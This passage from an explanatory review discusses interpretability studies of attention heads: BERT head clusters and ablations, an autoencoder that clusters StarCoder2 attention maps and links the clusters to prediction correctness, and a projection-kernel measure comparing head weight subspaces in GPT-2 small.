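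The dense heads do not fit the simple example. Uniform weights should barely change a head that already spreads its attention evenly, yet they lowered performance by 8.2 points, compared with 2.9 for zeroing the heads' output. Since the heads did more harm with uniform weights than with no output, their actual weights must matter, although Guan and colleagues concluded that the attention values were trivial because the loss was below 10%. The heads' features suggest one reason: unlike a uniform head, they give little attention to special tokens and a lot to distant words.

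Researchers can also replace a head's output with its average over many inputs, which is called mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both this average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation would therefore barely change a vertical head whose output is nearly constant, even if later layers depended on that constant. But the two methods sometimes have similar effects. In the Llama experiment on GSM8K, mean ablation of the top five heads lowered performance by 36.3%, and zeroing them lowered it by 40.6%.

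The result for vertical heads may also depend on the input text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the input came from Wikipedia or GitHub. It therefore uses a head's value vectors and outputs, as well as its attention weights, to determine whether the head is inactive. Guan and colleagues formed their clusters from attention weights alone and tested them only on SQuAD, so their vertical heads could be more useful on other inputs.

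### Attention within and between sentences

Guan and colleagues then disabled only part of each head's attention, either within a sentence or between sentences, for the heads in one cluster or in all the other clusters. For SQuAD, a "sentence" may mean the question or the whole passage, but they do not specify this.

| Condition | Diagonal heads | Dense-vertical heads |
|---|---|---|
| These heads lose attention within sentences | 16.96 | 80.28 |
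| These heads lose attention between sentences | 82.29 | 77.95 |
| Only these heads keep attention within sentences | 71.80 | 14.83 |
| Only these heads keep attention between sentences | 10.11 | 75.54 |

(The text of the paper gives 19.96 for the first value, but the table has 16.96.)

The evidence that diagonal heads handle local information is strong. Accuracy falls below 17 when they lose their attention within sentences, and is still 71.80 when they are the only heads that keep it. However, the first result partly repeats the earlier ablation, because removing attention within sentences from a diagonal head removes most of what it does.

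Guan and colleagues also concluded that BERT gets long-distance information mostly from the dense-vertical heads. These heads are sufficient, since accuracy is 75.54 when only they can attend between sentences. They are not necessary, however, because accuracy is slightly higher, at 77.95, when all the other heads can attend between sentences and they cannot. The other clusters together can therefore also supply this information. The dense heads, which favour distant tokens, are the obvious candidates, but the experiment did not test them separately.

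### An autoencoder for attention maps

All of these results depend on features that people designed. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to find the features itself. They treated each attention map as a black-and-white image and used a masked autoencoder, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

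The maps came from StarCoder2, a family of decoder-only models for programming. Its versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 attention heads, respectively. The inputs were Java files from a collection that excludes StarCoder2's training data, each cut to 256 tokens. Java has a strict grammar, so a program can find thousands of comparable places in real files, such as closing brackets.

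Each map has 256 × 256 weights, which the autoencoder divides into patches of 32 × 32. Because StarCoder2 is decoder-only, only 36 of the 64 patches contain any attention. The autoencoder receives half of the patches and reconstructs the rest. To do this well, it has to learn regularities, for example that a vertical stripe in one patch usually continues in the patch below.

The autoencoder had to be trained on the logarithms of the attention weights. In most heads, a few tokens receive nearly all the attention, and errors on those tokens would otherwise dominate the training. For weights of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.001, the gap between the first two is about 100 times the gap between the last two. Taking natural logarithms changes the gaps to 4.5 and 2.3 and keeps the weights in the same order. An otherwise identical autoencoder trained on raw weights produced corrupted patches.

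Katzy and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2. As a precaution, they used only maps from correct predictions, because wrong predictions might come with abnormal maps that would disrupt training. An autoencoder trained on one StarCoder2 model also worked on the other two. Its average error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on maps from its own model and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on maps from the others.

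### Clusters within each head

After training, the autoencoder turns any attention map into a vector of 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues collected vectors for 11 tasks, such as predicting a variable name, a number, an operator or the end of a line, with 10,000 inputs per task. This gave up to 211 million maps per model, too many to cluster together, so they clustered each head's 110,000 maps separately. They first reduced the vectors to eight dimensions with UMAP, a method similar in purpose to t-SNE, and then used HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and does not need the number of clusters set in advance.

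Guan and colleagues' method gives each head a single type, based on its average attention map over 1,000 inputs. If a head attended to [SEP] on half of the inputs and to neighbouring tokens on the other half, its average would show a mixture that occurs on none of them. Clustering each head's maps separately can detect such changes between inputs. In the 3B model, most heads had only a few clusters. The 7B model had much more variety, particularly in later layers, while the 15B model had fewer heads with highly varied maps than the 7B model.

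One cluster grouped maps whose diagonals differed in position and strength, so the method did not depend on the exact location of a pattern. Some of the other clusters contained square structures, and Katzy and colleagues knew of no earlier description of them.

One of the 11 tasks was a control whose input was 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The resulting maps had few recognisable structures. One resembled the diagonals found with real code, but no map had squares. Katzy and colleagues suggested that squares may indicate heads doing meaningful computation.

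That is possible, but the comparison uses only a few example maps. Random tokens also differ from Java in several ways at once, since they have no syntax, few repeated tokens and an unnatural share of rare ones. The squares might follow the nested blocks of a Java file or its repeated punctuation. Shuffling the tokens of real files would be a more informative control because it would change only their order.

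The clusters also do not correspond neatly to shapes. Two maps with similar squares at different scales ended up in separate clusters, because the autoencoder represents an image as a whole rather than as a combination of smaller parts. A head may therefore have more clusters than kinds of behaviour. Katzy and colleagues suggest using convolutional networks to find individual shapes such as squares.

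### Predicting and changing the output

Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the clusters were related to the correctness of the model's predictions. For each prediction, they recorded which cluster every head's map belonged to, and used these records to train a classifier based on decision trees to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

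Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names, text strings, true-or-false values and random gaps. It was highest for the end of a line, at just over 70% with the 15B model. The clusters therefore contain some information about correctness, but little for several tasks. Comparing them with the probability StarCoder2 assigned to its own prediction would show whether the attention maps add anything to that signal, which takes much less compute to obtain.

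The classifier also gave each head a score estimating how much its cluster moved the classifier towards "correct" or "wrong". Katzy and colleagues zeroed growing numbers of heads with the most positive scores, the most negative scores or scores near zero, as well as heads chosen without regard to score. Each test used 1,000 predictions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong.

Zeroing a few heads with extreme scores improved the results. The largest gain was on the end-of-line task with the 15B model, where correct predictions rose by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The largest gain for text strings was 112, with the 3B model. Zeroing more heads caused a sudden collapse, in which every correct prediction became wrong and no wrong one became correct. In the 3B model, this happened after zeroing about 100 negative or 200 positive heads for text strings, and 200 negative or 400 positive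 heads for line endings. Zeroing random heads or heads with scores near zero caused only a gradual decline.

The random control makes this stronger evidence that the selected heads matter than Guan and colleagues' ablations. But zeroing heads at either extreme of the score could first help and then cause a collapse, so the sign of a head's score does not show whether the head is useful or harmful. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits that can each produce an answer, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit fails. They note that this explanation needs more research.

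The gain of 13.6% also depends on a test set in which half of the predictions were wrong. Suppose the ablation corrected 300 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and changed 29 of the 1,000 correct ones to wrong, for a net gain of 271. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would add 3.0 points of accuracy and remove 2.6, for a net gain of 0.4 points, and for a model that is right 95% of the time, the ablation would lower accuracy.

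Because the clustering was separate for each head, a cluster in one head has no defined relation to a cluster in another. The study can show that a head has several recurring patterns, but not how many of the 1,920 heads share a pattern, so it does not classify heads the way the BERT-large study did. Comparing the clusters' average vectors across heads could produce such a classification. The inputs had a fixed length of 256 tokens, so the study does not show how the patterns change with longer inputs. The squares may also be specific to code, since all the inputs were Java. Extending the method to ordinary language would be harder because automatic parsers are less reliable there, so comparable examples would be harder to collect.

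### Comparing heads by their weights

An attention map depends on the text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) avoids this by comparing the weight matrices that a head uses to make its queries, keys, values and output. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices spans 64 independent directions in the 768-dimensional space of the hidden states. If the output directions of one head overlap with the query directions of a later head, the first can influence where the second attends.

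Their measure of overlap, the projection kernel, is

PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_m

where m is the number of directions and the θ values are the principal angles between the two sets, which come from matching the closest directions first. Two directions that coincide add 1, and two at right angles add 0. If one head writes to the first and second axes of a space and another reads from the second and third, the overlap is 1. For two random sets of 64 directions in GPT-2 small, the expected overlap is 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64.

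Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measure on heads whose roles were known from the task with Mary and John. In about 81% of comparisons, a random pair of heads with the same role overlapped more than a random pair without a shared role. But pairs with the same role are rare. Only 15 of the 10,296 pairs were pairs of induction heads, for example. Most pairs with a high overlap therefore still did not share a known role, so grouping heads by overlap alone would not recover these roles reliably.

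In GPT-2 small, the overlaps did reveal that head 7 of layer 4 (counting from zero) had unusually strong connections to many earlier and later heads. Its attention map was almost purely diagonal, with each token attending mostly to itself, so the head may relay information from one layer to the next. The residual connection already does this, and Yamagiwa and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

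In BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B, their measure also matched the known roles of heads better than an older weight-based score did. But all three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and many larger models share keys and values between heads, which makes the heads harder to tell apart by their weights. The measure also does not identify what a head does, so the researchers had to go back to the attention map to find the role of head 7 in layer 4.
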